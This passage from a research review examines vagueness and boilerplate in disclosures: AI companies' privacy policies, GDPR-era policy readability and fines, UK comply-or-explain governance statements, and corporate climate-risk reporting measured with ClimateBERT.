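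Tao and colleagues measured vagueness with the word list Wagner used. The share of sentences containing at least one listed word fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 75 percent in 2025, close to the 72 percent Wagner found for websites in 2021. This fall is weak evidence that the policies became clearer, because the mix of companies changed from year to year and the number of listed words per policy rose from around 200 to around 300. Tao and colleagues also cite research that found a growing proportion of vague statements in website policies in general.

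The researchers also examined 3,463 changes to individual sentences, some of which weakened a promise. Mistral, a French developer, changed its claim that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data to "good practices". In May 2025 it deleted a statement that it used "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove identifying details before training. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened one sentence by adding "only" to a description of when it stored personal information.

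Other changes made the text less specific without weakening any promise. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the CCPA with "local law", so Californian readers no longer see the name of the law that protects them. xAI changed "U.S. privacy laws" to "applicable privacy laws". Tao and colleagues think that companies do this so that one passage can cover many states and countries without constant rewriting. If they are right, having to comply with many laws can make a policy vaguer even when no single law carries a heavy penalty.

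Providers also seem to copy one another. In xAI's policy, a passage about users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings closely resembles an earlier one in Anthropic's, with a few words changed. Tao and colleagues suggest that companies borrowed such language to avoid overlooking something when they had to describe a new kind of data.

Many changes coincided with new products. In December 2023, at about the time it launched a product, Mistral replaced a statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with a description of the data it collected. Other changes followed action by regulators. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added information about model training to its policy and stated its legal grounds for using personal data. Enforcement seems to have made that policy longer and more informative, but the Italian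 authority was applying European rules that require such explanations, whereas a deception case over a broken promise does not require them. The researchers present all of these matches in timing as correlations.

### Enforcement and the growth in data use

Neither Wagner nor Tao and colleagues separate the effect of enforcement from the growth in what companies do with data. A website that once recorded only email addresses may now track its visitors' locations and share data with dozens of advertisers. An accurate policy would now be longer than the old one even if the company did not fear the FTC. It might also be vaguer, since "our advertising partners" is easier to keep up to date than a list of names.

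Wagner's comparison of policies that mention the CCPA with policies that don't comes closest to isolating the effect of a legal change. But the CCPA, like the SEC's risk-factor requirement, changed disclosure duties and liability together, and companies with more to disclose were probably more likely to mention it. The effect of the FTC's power over deception is even harder to study this way, because that power already covered nearly all commercial websites when they began to post policies.

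A better study could compare organizations under the FTC's authority with nonprofits, many of which are outside it. For-profit and nonprofit colleges, for example, collect similar information from applicants, so a researcher could compare how their privacy policies changed after a prominent FTC case. If only the for-profit colleges' policies became vaguer, enforcement would be a likely cause. The difference might understate the effect, though, because lawyers for nonprofits may copy corporate policies.

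Researchers could also follow the competitors of a company that the FTC has charged. If other dating apps broadened their lists of recipients after the OkCupid case without sharing any more data, that would be good evidence of defensive drafting. Researchers would have to observe where the apps send data, which is possible for many mobile apps. Wagner cites a study in which 40 percent of apps behaved inconsistently with their privacy policies. Because such mismatches are common and FTC cases are few, most companies that break a promise probably never hear from the agency, which is a reason to doubt that fear of it explains much of the vagueness.

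## Privacy policies under the European duty to be clear

For years, a US website could lower its risk of an FTC deception case by promising very little. The European Union's GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, makes that harder by listing what organizations must tell people about the use of their personal data and requiring them to write it clearly. A vague privacy policy can therefore violate the regulation even if it is accurate and the company keeps its promises.

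### A list of contents and a duty to be clear

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what an organization must tell people about its use of their data. Article 13 applies when the organization collects data directly from a person. It must give its contact details, its purposes and legal grounds for using the data, the recipients, the storage period and the person's rights, among other items. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source, such as a data broker, and also requires the organization to state the kinds of data and where they came from. The laws on frontier AI frameworks also list what a framework must contain.

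Article 12 requires organizations to provide the information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language", wording that also appears in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). A company that breaks any of these articles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Thomas Helbing warns in *General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)*, a practitioner's guide, that the duties conflict, because a more complete and detailed text is harder to read.

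The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory group of European regulators, acknowledged an "inherent tension" between giving comprehensive information and being concise, according to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*. The Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) recommend layered notices, which let readers go straight to the part they want instead of scrolling through the whole text. The guidelines also call for "concrete and definitive" wording that an average member of the intended audience would understand.

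A regulator can check whether a policy includes the required items much more easily than whether it is clearly written. If an online shop's policy leaves out how long the shop keeps customers' addresses, anyone can find the omission by reading the policy once. But if the policy says "we retain data for as long as necessary for the purposes described above", the regulator has to argue about how an average customer would understand it. The guidelines suggest "readability testing", but Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, point out that they don't say which test to use, and that the European Court of Justice hasn't settled the question. A company worried about fines therefore has more reason to add missing items than to simplify its sentences.

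### Thousands of policies before and after the GDPR

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before the GDPR with later versions of the same policies. Of these, 3,084 came from websites popular in EU countries and 3,592 from popular websites around the world, with 398 in both sets. More than 45 percent of the policies changed between March and July 2018, so companies were reacting to the GDPR deadline.

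| Measure | EU set | Global set |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before | 1,936 words | 1,709 words |
| Average length after | 2,621 words | 2,140 words |
| Policies that began / stopped meeting a requirement | 15.1% / 10.3% | 10.7% / 7.1% |
| Policies that became more / less specific | 25.2% / 22.7% | 19.4% / 17.8% |

The last two rows are averages over several checks. Policies became 35 percent longer in the EU set and 25 percent longer in the global set, adding to the longer trend that Wagner measured. Sentences still averaged more than 43 words in both sets, and companies used the passive voice as often as before.

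Policies in the EU set may have become slightly better looking. The researchers paid 470 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to rate 20 screenshots each. Participants didn't know that the study compared old and new versions. They found the old EU policies attractive in 47.7 percent of ratings and the new ones in 51.1 percent. The share of ratings in which they found an EU policy clean and simple rose from 59.2 to 62.5 percent. Ratings of the global set showed no clear change. Both EU results are barely statistically significant, and neither would remain so under the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied to their measures of length and style. The researchers also told participants not to read the text, so the study can't show whether anyone understood the new policies better.

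The evidence on content is stronger. Linden and colleagues identified the subject of each passage using software trained on the same 115 expert-labelled policies as Wagner's classifier. The number of EU policies that covered data storage rose by about half, and more policies explained how users could see or correct their data. The researchers also drew seven requirements from a checklist by the UK's privacy regulator. More policies began to meet a requirement than stopped meeting it. The New York Times added a promise to give readers at least 30 days' notice of important changes to its policy, while OnlyFans dropped a promise to notify users of such changes. A year or so after the GDPR took effect, an average of 59 percent of EU policies met each requirement.

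For most of their specificity checks, Linden and colleagues used this formula:

Specificity = 1 − (passages that leave the detail unspecified ÷ all passages on the subject)

"We collect your personal information" leaves the type of data unspecified, while "we collect your health data" names it. A policy with four passages about collecting data, one of which leaves the type unspecified, would score 0.75. The paper concludes that policies became more specific overall, but the gains barely outnumber the losses. The researchers also had no practical way to check these scores against human readers.

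The formula can also lower a policy's score for telling users more. The Human Rights Campaign, a US advocacy group, added a passage saying that it might release information if the law required it, but didn't say what kind of information. An addition like this lowers the score, as it does with the Japanese risk disclosures. Two other checks err in the opposite direction by counting the purposes a policy gives for using data, which makes a company look more specific when it finds more uses for its customers' data.

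The global set is an imperfect comparison group, because many websites outside the EU have European users and must follow the GDPR too. But length, coverage and compliance all rose more in the EU set, as one would expect if the law caused the changes. The GDPR seems to have made policies longer and more complete without making them much more or less specific.

### Why companies might disclose more without writing better

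*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) explains this pattern with a simple game between a company and a regulator. Suppose a privacy policy is worth 100 to a company. Disclosing everything on the list costs 30, and writing it readably another 30. If the regulator finds a fault, the company ends up with nothing. An inspection detects missing content 90 percent of the time but unreadable writing only 60 percent of the time.

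A well-funded regulator checks for both. A company that fulfils both duties keeps 100 − 60 = 40. One that ignores readability saves 30 but has only a 40 percent chance of getting away with it, so it can expect 0.4 × 70 = 28. It does better by writing readably. In general, the company will fulfil both duties if the cost of each is below this threshold:

Threshold = value of the policy × p ÷ (1 + p)

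Here p is the chance that an inspection detects unreadable writing. At 60 percent, the threshold is 37.5.

A regulator with less money can check only one thing per policy. Suppose it checks readability 60 percent of the time and content the rest. A company that ignores readability can now expect 70 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 44.8, more than the 40 it would keep by fulfilling both duties. The model therefore predicts that the GDPR will improve disclosure more than readability, and that extra money for regulators will mainly improve readability.

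### Disclosure and readability in Germany

To test these predictions, Ganglmair and colleagues collected 585,329 German-language policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between 2014 and mid-2021. The firms had 36 employees on average, so the sample includes many ordinary businesses as well as large ones.

The researchers measured disclosure in two ways. They used LDA, the topic method described earlier, to count how many subjects a policy covers. They also counted its words, giving more weight to words on topics that often appear in paragraphs with terms from Articles 13 and 14. For example, if a topic is twice as common in those paragraphs as in privacy policies generally, each word on it counts double. Adding a long welcome message therefore raises this score little.

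For readability, they used a German version of the Flesch score:

German reading ease = 180 − (words per sentence) − 58.5 × (syllables per word)

The average policy has 17.8 words per sentence and 2.16 syllables per word, which gives a readability score of about 36. The researchers also had people compare pairs of short passages and say which was easier to read. Of the formulas they tested, a Swedish index based on sentence length and the share of long words best matched these roughly 4,000 judgments, so they used it as a second measure.

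After adjusting for differences between firms and years, the number of topics disclosed rose by about 63 percent and the weighted word count by about 118 percent. The paper gives lower figures, about 50 and 80 percent, because it treats logarithmic coefficients as percentages. Readability changed very little, with the German Flesch score getting about 4 percent worse and the Swedish index improving by 0.4 percent.

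The 2026 follow-up by Gambato and colleagues repeated the comparison with 33 readability formulas. Policies became harder to read on 22 of them and easier on seven. Before the GDPR, policies tended to get easier towards the end. Afterwards, the later parts got harder. The researchers suggest that companies took more care with the opening, which more people read, than with the required disclosures further down.

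Some of this decline may come from the list itself. German companies now have to tell people about their right to "Datenübertragbarkeit" (data portability), a seven-syllable word. Using the term lowers a policy's Flesch score, however clearly the drafter explains the right.

A regulator could still set a minimum readability score, as some US states do for insurance contracts. Gambato and colleagues estimate that fewer than 30 percent of the German privacy policies would pass the equivalent of the Texas standard. A minimum score would make readability easier to enforce, but a company could meet it by splitting long sentences without explaining anything better.

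### Larger firms and better-funded regulators

Readability fell less at large firms than at smaller ones. Among companies with at least 250 employees, which make up only about 2 percent of the sample, the German Flesch score fell by 0.5 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. It fell by 4.1 percent among firms with fewer than ten employees and by 4.6 percent among those with 10 to 249. This may be because large firms expect more attention from regulators, as assumed in the model, or because they can afford better lawyers and editors.

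The researchers also looked at whether regulatory attention mattered. The German score fell by 3.2 percent in industries where the UK's privacy regulator had brought the most cases per firm before the GDPR, by 4.8 percent in industries with a medium number of cases, and by 4.5 percent in industries with none, so readability didn't improve steadily with enforcement.

Germany offers a more direct test because each of its 16 states has its own data protection regulator for private companies. All of them enforce the same law, which took effect everywhere on the same day, and each company answers to the regulator in the state where it is headquartered. The regulators' funding ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm in 2018. If privacy policies stayed more readable under the better-funded regulators, differences in legal wording or language couldn't explain it.

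Ganglmair and colleagues found that the readability of privacy policies fell slightly less under better-funded regulators. Their estimates imply that the German Flesch score fell by about 4.1 percent under a regulator with €5 per firm and by about 3.3 percent under one with €44. Funding had no detectable effect on how much companies disclosed, which also fits the model.

This is weak evidence that better-funded regulators get clearer policies. The effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it doesn't appear on the Swedish index. The statistical tests also group the data by firm instead of by state. Because thousands of firms share each regulator, the study has far fewer independent comparisons than its sample size suggests, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the paper reports. The same analysis links higher budgets to less readable policies before the GDPR, and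 the later advantage offsets only part of that.

The state-by-state results in the 2026 follow-up don't show a clear pattern either. Readability fell in every state, most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the better-funded northeast, and least in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the less well-funded southwest. One would expect the opposite if money were the main influence, but these two states differ in many other ways, so they don't disprove the average effect.

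### Fines for unclear notices

Regulators have fined companies for unclear notices, though usually for missing or scattered information as well. In January 2019 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million, partly because it had not obtained valid consent for personalized advertising. The CNIL also objected that Google had spread essential information across several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. It found that Google had described its purposes for using data too vaguely and had given no storage period for some data. By counting the steps, the CNIL could verify that information was hard to find. The case shows that a layered notice can contribute to a fine if its layers are badly designed.

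The CNIL didn't order Google to rewrite its policy. A new version took effect the day after the fine and made Google's Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. But Google had announced that change the month before, so the fine provides little evidence about how companies respond to a penalty for unclear writing.

In September 2021, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data. Users couldn't match each use of their data to its legal ground, and they had to piece together information from several linked pages. WhatsApp also hadn't properly informed people without accounts whose phone numbers it processed from users' contact lists. The Commission had proposed a fine of no more than €50 million, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, told it to reconsider.

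The Commission gave WhatsApp three months to fix its notices. In November 2021 the company published a new European policy with more detail about what data it collected, why it used the data and on what legal grounds. WhatsApp said its practices hadn't changed. A regulator that can punish missing explanations gives companies a reason to add detail, even if that makes the document longer. After the OkCupid case, a lawyer might instead advise leaving detail out.

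A more recent fine also concerned information that was easy to check. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for unlawful transfers of data to China. About €45 million of this was for an earlier privacy policy that didn't name China among the countries involved or explain that staff there could access data stored elsewhere. TikTok had added this information in December 2022, and the regulator accepted the new wording. The company could fix the fault with a few specific sentences, without making the rest of its policy easier to read.

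In October 2025 the European Data Protection Board chose the GDPR's transparency duties as the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2026. This may produce better evidence, because national regulators will examine the same duties in the same year. Researchers could then test whether companies that weren't fined also rewrite their policies. Gambato and Krämer's *Mannheim Privacy Policy Panel (MaPPP)* could be a starting point. It covers nearly 1.8 million policies from 311,539 German firms, but it ends in 2021, so researchers would have to extend it.

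## Comply-or-explain statements on corporate governance

Companies in the regimes described so far could face a lawsuit or a fine over what they wrote. British companies' corporate governance statements carry much less legal risk. A listed company must say whether it follows a national code and give its reasons where it doesn't, but it faces little legal penalty for a poor reason. If companies wrote boilerplate only because they feared liability, these statements should contain very little of it.

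### How the Code works

The UK Corporate Governance Code grew out of rules that the Cadbury Committee published in 1992, after a series of corporate scandals. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and company reporting, now maintains it. Every company must apply the Code's broad principles, such as that directors should promote the company's desired culture. A company may depart from the Code's more specific provisions if it explains why, an approach known as comply or explain. For example, one provision is that the chair should leave within nine years of joining the board.

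The Code isn't a law, but the UK Listing Rules require companies to report on it. A company that departs from a provision must disclose this and give its reasons, according to *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It is mostly up to shareholders to decide whether the reasons are good enough.

*Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) describes how comply-or-explain should work in theory. Investors read the explanations, and if they find a departure from the code unjustified, they sell their shares or vote against the board. The share price then falls, which gives the company a reason to improve its governance or explain the departure properly. In a survey the paper cites, fund managers said they would pay an average of 14 percent more for well-governed companies in Europe and North America. However,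 the theory depends on investors reading the explanations.

### Explanations from 1998 to 2004

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) found in *Corporate governance in the UK* that large British companies increasingly followed the code of the time, but often gave standard explanations when they didn't. The detailed figures come from the working paper of the same title (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), which checks 1,286 annual reports from 245 non-financial companies against eight provisions.

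Companies complied in 85 percent of these checks. The researchers sorted the remaining cases by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one, or a specific one with details that an outsider could verify. For example, the code asked boards to name a senior independent director, someone other than the chair to whom shareholders could take concerns. Reuters hadn't named one in 1999 because it considered the appointment unnecessary at the time, which the researchers classed as a general explanation. They classed BBA's explanation as specific. The engineering company hadn't named one in 1998 because three new directors had joined within the past year and it wanted to let the board settle first.

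Companies gave no reason for about 17 percent of departures, even though the rules required one. For most provisions, companies left about two of every ten departures unexplained, gave general reasons for six, and gave specific reasons for two. These figures may overstate the quality of the explanations, because the researchers didn't judge whether a specific reason made business sense.

Specific explanations became more common after 2001, but individual companies didn't improve their explanations. A typical company repeated the same explanation every year until it started to comply. Companies with poor explanations started complying sooner, which raised the average quality of the explanations that remained.

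Share prices suggest few investors used the explanations. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons earned shareholders about 5 percent a year more than companies with general or missing explanations. Between companies of similar size and valuation, the gap exceeded 12 percent. If investors had treated a poor explanation as a warning sign, they would have sold those shares early, and later returns wouldn't have differed so much. The comparison doesn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so explanations probably don't account for the whole gap.

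Shareholders in the supermarket chain Morrison apparently didn't object to its departures from the code while the business was doing well. In 2004 it departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors (board members from outside its management). It explained that its directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Then Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The shareholders wanted Morrison to comply, and a better explanation would probably not have satisfied them.

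### British and German explanations compared

Seidl and colleagues examined statements that 129 of the largest listed companies in Britain and 128 in Germany published in 2006. They found 708 departures and classified the explanations by the kind of argument the company made:

| | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that followed every provision | 52% | 14% |
| **Explanations for departures** | | |
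| No reason given | 15% | 39% |
| Alternative practice described, but no reason given | 17% | 8% |
| Empty reason | 9% | 9% |
| Objection to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| Reason specific to the company's situation | 52% | 22% |

An empty reason looks like an explanation but has no content. The photo-printing company CeWe Color, for instance, said it was departing from a provision because it wanted to maintain its existing practice.

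German law required companies to declare departures from the governance code but not to justify them, although the code recommended an explanation. The lack of a legal requirement probably explains some of the missing reasons. But the German code was only four years old, and the German sample included much smaller companies, many of them controlled by families with little need to persuade outside investors, so the comparison can't show how much the legal difference mattered.

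The British results look much better here than in the earlier study, and much of the difference comes from the definitions. If a company said it was keeping its chairman because of his experience, Seidl and colleagues could count that as a reason, while Faure-Grimaud and colleagues would have classed it as general unless it included something verifiable. The 2009 study also covered only the largest companies. Both studies found departures with no explanation. This is the most objective category, and the hardest to blame on cautious lawyers, because omitting a required reason breaks the rules.

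### The FRC's recent reviews

More recent evidence comes mainly from the FRC, which reads a sample of 100 annual reports each year. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) described an earlier review in which more companies than expected claimed full compliance but couldn't demonstrate it. The FRC's 2023 review found unexplained departures and boilerplate with too little detail to convince a reader, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*.

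In its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting*, published in November 2025, the FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear explanations that fitted their circumstances. But far fewer companies were giving explanations at all. The number in the review's sample that disclosed any departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25. Some of the fall reflects real changes in governance. For example, many companies used to depart from a provision on executive pensions, but only three did in 2025.

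The explanations may be better partly because there are fewer of them. If companies with weak reasons stop departing from the code, or stop admitting that they do, the average explanation will improve even if no company writes a better one. This happened after 2001. The review also doesn't report what share of departures companies explained well, so it isn't directly comparable with the older studies.

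The FRC still found boilerplate in many places outside the explanations. Its example was "People are central to our success", a sentence that appears in many companies' reports. Some companies repeated the wording of the Code without saying how they applied it. Most companies mentioned embedding their culture, but many did so in generic terms.

The next review, in November 2026, was the first under a revised Code. The number of companies that disclosed a departure rose to 39, and *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (FRC, 2026) described the quality of explanations as inconsistent. The FRC also found that reports too often described what a board had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. Companies may have become more willing to admit departures, but the rise might also come from the new Code or a different mix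 of companies.

### Five tests of a good explanation

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance for companies and investors, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026). A good explanation should:

- describe the background to the departure;
- give a convincing reason for what the company does instead;
- consider the risks and say how the company is reducing them;
- say whether the company intends to comply, and when;
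- be understandable and persuasive.

The first four were already under discussion in 2012, when CFA Institute's *To Comply or Not to Comply?* (2012) listed them.

The FRC's 2025 review gives two examples concerning a provision that asks boards to have an outsider help review their performance at least every three years. In the weak example, a company says it used an internal questionnaire instead, and that anonymity was enough to get honest answers. A reader can't tell when an outsider last helped review the board, why the company didn't hire one this year or whether it plans to.

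In the stronger example, an external review was due in 2021, but the company thought it would be of limited benefit because so many directors had joined or left. The board carried out internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of an outside survey, and would decide during 2025 what to do next. This explanation gives the background, a reason, an alternative and some dates. But it doesn't discuss the risks of going without an external review, and the company promises only to make a decision, without giving a date for complying. Shareholders do have enough information to ask why the same excuse had lasted for three years.

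### Why companies write boilerplate without much legal risk

In its announcement of the guidance, the FRC (2026) explained that many companies, investors and advisers had come to treat departures from the code with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better, and produce boilerplate that reveals little about how they are run.

This is the FRC's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits the earlier evidence. In 2005 the chairman of the publishing company Informa complained in a letter to the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organizations ignored explanations at best, and at worst criticized companies for not ticking every box. An investor can easily do both by counting a company's departures from the code without reading its reasons. A company then gains nothing from writing a good explanation and can avoid criticism only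 by complying, or by saying it does.

ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, says in *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* that its recommendations often depend on how convincingly a company explains its departure from a provision of the governance code. Researchers could check this by comparing votes at companies that explain their departure from the same provision well with votes at those that explain it badly.

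Copying and low effort are likely causes too. Seidl and colleagues suspected from their interviews that companies look to their peers when they write these statements. A company that repeats last year's explanation, or gives none, saves its staff work. These causes are hard to tell apart, because a busy drafter who expects nobody to read the statement has good reason to copy existing text.

Directors have some liability for these reports. *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*, part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires a company to include a governance statement in its directors' report. Under section 463 of the Companies Act, *Liability for false or misleading statements in reports* (2006), a director must compensate the company for losses caused by an untrue or misleading statement in that report, but only if the director knew the statement was untrue or misleading,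 or was reckless about it. A director is liable for an omission only if they knew it was dishonest concealment of an important fact. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the section as a shield because directors are liable to the company and not to third parties.

Suppose a company writes that it kept its chair for a tenth year to finish negotiating a merger. A director would be liable under this section only if the explanation was false or misleading, the director knew this or was reckless as to whether it was, and the company lost money as a result. An honest director has little reason to replace that explanation with a vague phrase about continuity, except perhaps to keep the negotiations secret.

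The section took effect in January 2007, after companies had published the statements that both early studies examined. Directors may have been less sure of their protection before then, so fear of liability could have contributed to the poor explanations of those years. But the FRC was still finding boilerplate in 2025. Lawyers may also carry over cautious habits from documents with higher legal risk, such as share prospectuses.

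The false claims of full compliance are harder to attribute to legal caution. A drafter worried mainly about liability would hesitate to claim that the company had followed every provision, because readers can check this against the rest of the report. According to the FRC's 2026 guidance, several companies made this claim despite a clear departure that they hadn't disclosed. Some of them probably made a mistake, but they were evidently more concerned with appearing to comply than with avoiding a statement that someone could prove false.

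Boilerplate can therefore appear without strong liability, although liability could still make it worse in other regimes. To test this, researchers could compare British companies that also list shares in New York, and so face American shareholder lawsuits, with similar companies listed only in London. If liability matters, the New York group should give vaguer explanations. GlaxoSmithKline, which is in that group, gave one of the most detailed explanations in the 2005 working paper. It kept two-year notice periods for its executives in 2002 and explained that one-year contracts would make its pay less competitive and weaken the protection of its intellectual property.

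## Corporate climate-risk disclosures

Many companies reported on climate risk voluntarily before several countries made such reporting compulsory. Researchers can therefore study what companies wrote when little required them to be precise, and whether a legal duty changed it.

### Four areas of reporting

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Two years later the task force recommended that companies report on four areas:

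- governance: who oversees climate risk on the board and in management;
- strategy: how climate change could affect the business and its finances;
- risk management: how the company finds and handles these risks;
- metrics and targets: figures such as greenhouse gas emissions, and plans to cut them.

Disclosures on governance and risk management mostly require companies to describe their procedures. A valve maker can write that its audit committee reviews climate risk twice a year, which takes almost no effort and reveals little. To report metrics, it has to measure its plants' emissions and publish a number that somebody may check.

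More than 2,000 companies and associations endorsed the recommendations while they were still voluntary almost everywhere. Governments then began to write them into law. The UK has required large companies to report on this basis since April 2022. New Zealand's law covers about 200 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers, starting with the 2023 financial year (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose*). The task force disbanded in October 2023, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), whose standards cover much the same material, took over its monitoring work.

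### Disclosure by the task force's supporters

In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke examined whether companies disclosed more after endorsing the recommendations. They built a language model called ClimateBERT to find climate information in annual reports and sort it into the four areas. They trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then ran it on six years of annual reports, up to 2020, from more than 800 companies that supported the task force.

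The share of the companies' annual reporting devoted to climate disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points after 2017. Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies disclosed especially little about strategy or about metrics and targets, the areas investors most need to judge a company's exposure. The researchers concluded that endorsing the task force was cheap talk, meaning a statement that requires nothing of the company making it and that nobody can readily check. They also suspected that companies had moved existing information under new headings.

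The task force's own review estimated a rise of 6.0 percentage points, but it used yes-or-no checks and included companies that hadn't endorsed the recommendations, so the two figures aren't really comparable. The ClimateBERT sample included only companies that had endorsed them, so it has no comparison group to show what endorsement itself changed.

Companies may also leave out metrics without meaning to hide anything. When Gehricke and colleagues surveyed 70 companies and users of climate reports in New Zealand, the most common complaints were a lack of reliable data and the cost of preparing the reports. A company doesn't need emissions data to describe its governance, such as its audit committee.

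Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) describe the public version of the model in *ClimateBert*. They took an existing language model and trained it further on just over 2 million paragraphs from news articles, research abstracts and company reports, hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. Then they trained it for particular tasks on smaller sets of paragraphs, each labelled by at least four experts. The extra climate training nearly halved the model's error in predicting hidden words, but it helped less with the tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for recognizing climate paragraphs rose from 0.986 to at best 0.991, and the score for telling risks from opportunities rose from 0.825 to 0.838. Judging what climate passages say is evidently harder than finding them.

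### The cheap-talk index

The same four researchers then turned to companies' promises. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, they had the model classify climate statements as commitments or not, and as specific or not. Their index is:

Cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

Suppose the company with the Dayton valve plant publishes ten climate commitments. Four are specific, such as "we will cut Dayton's emissions by 30 percent by 2030", and six are vague, such as "we strive to reduce our footprint". Its index is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If it repeats all ten next year and adds five more vague ones, the index rises to 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73, even though readers still get the same information and just have more to read. If it deletes every vague promise instead, the index falls to 0. A company whose only commitment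 is to cut emissions by 1 percent by 2050 also scores 0, because the index doesn't measure how ambitious a promise is or whether the company keeps it.

The sample was 14,584 annual reports from the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World index, a list of large companies in developed countries. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments increased by nearly 20 percent and cheap talk by almost 80 percent, according to a summary by Bingler, Kraus and colleagues. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150 percent and cheap talk by more than 60 percent.

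The researchers chose annual reports partly because these are legally binding, which they thought would encourage accuracy. Cheap talk spread in them despite the substantial legal risk. Voluntary reports, which carry less legal risk, have changed in a similar way. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Kim 2026) describes an analysis, using language models, of more than 15,000 voluntary reports from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. The reports became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional. Companies reporting for the first time with little to say explain part of this, but specificity and the use of numbers also declined at companies that had reported for years.

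Kim thinks companies respond to pressure mainly where outsiders can easily see the result. Anyone can tell whether a company has published a report or adopted a named framework, but there is much less agreement on how specific a report should be. German firms responded similarly to the GDPR, adding the required items to their privacy policies without making the policies easier to read.

### Links with initiatives, emissions and bad news

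Bingler and colleagues had expected companies that supported the task force to make more specific commitments. But after adjusting for companies' finances and other differences, they found that supporters' cheap-talk index was about 0.04 higher, or one extra vague promise in every 25. From 2017 on, once the recommendations existed, the difference was smaller and only marginally significant. Kim found more favorable results in US sustainability reports. Companies that adopted the task force's framework used less promotional language and disclosed more bad news, though they may have differed from other companies to begin with.

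Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign aimed at large emitters, scored about 0.04 lower on the index. Companies whose climate goals the Science Based Targets initiative had approved showed no clear difference. In their summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues concluded that shareholder engagement does the most to make companies' disclosures specific. That is plausible, since an investor who keeps asking for a number is unlikely to accept a vague answer. But the campaign chose companies for their large emissions, and such companies may already have measured their emissions more carefully.

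Companies with more cheap talk didn't increase their emissions faster over the whole decade, but they did between 2017 and 2020. That result was clearest for total emissions, though, which include those of suppliers and customers and are harder to measure than a company's own.

Companies with more negative environmental news made vaguer commitments, and companies with vaguer commitments had somewhat more negative news the following year. These companies might use vague commitments to repair their reputations, or the vagueness might be a sign of poor environmental management. They might also be in industries where both accidents and public statements about the climate are common.

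*Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) warns against reading motives into such correlations. An environmental incident need not involve greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is). An oil spill is bad environmental news even if the company has never misled anyone about its emissions. A fast-growing company may also emit more and publish more general promises without either causing the other. None of these correlations shows that a company intended to deceive, or that making its promises more specific would reduce its emissions.

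### Whether mandates made the text more specific

Bingler and colleagues saw France as evidence for compulsory reporting. Large financial institutions there have had to report on climate risk since 2016, and by 2020 French disclosures were much more extensive, with much more emphasis on strategy and metrics. This suggests that a mandate can reduce cherry-picking. However, other differences between France and other countries may have contributed, and a long passage about metrics can still be vague.

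Gehricke and colleagues turned New Zealand's legal requirements for climate disclosures into 58 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company explains which body is responsible for climate risk. A language model answered the questions for each report, and in a check of ten reports, more than 91 percent of its answers were correct. The average share of "yes" answers almost doubled in the first year that disclosure was compulsory. Even under the mandate, companies did best on governance, the easiest area, where they came close to a perfect score. They scored lowest on metrics and targets, which also improved least. Many companies used first-year exemptions from the hardest items, including the financial effects of climate change.

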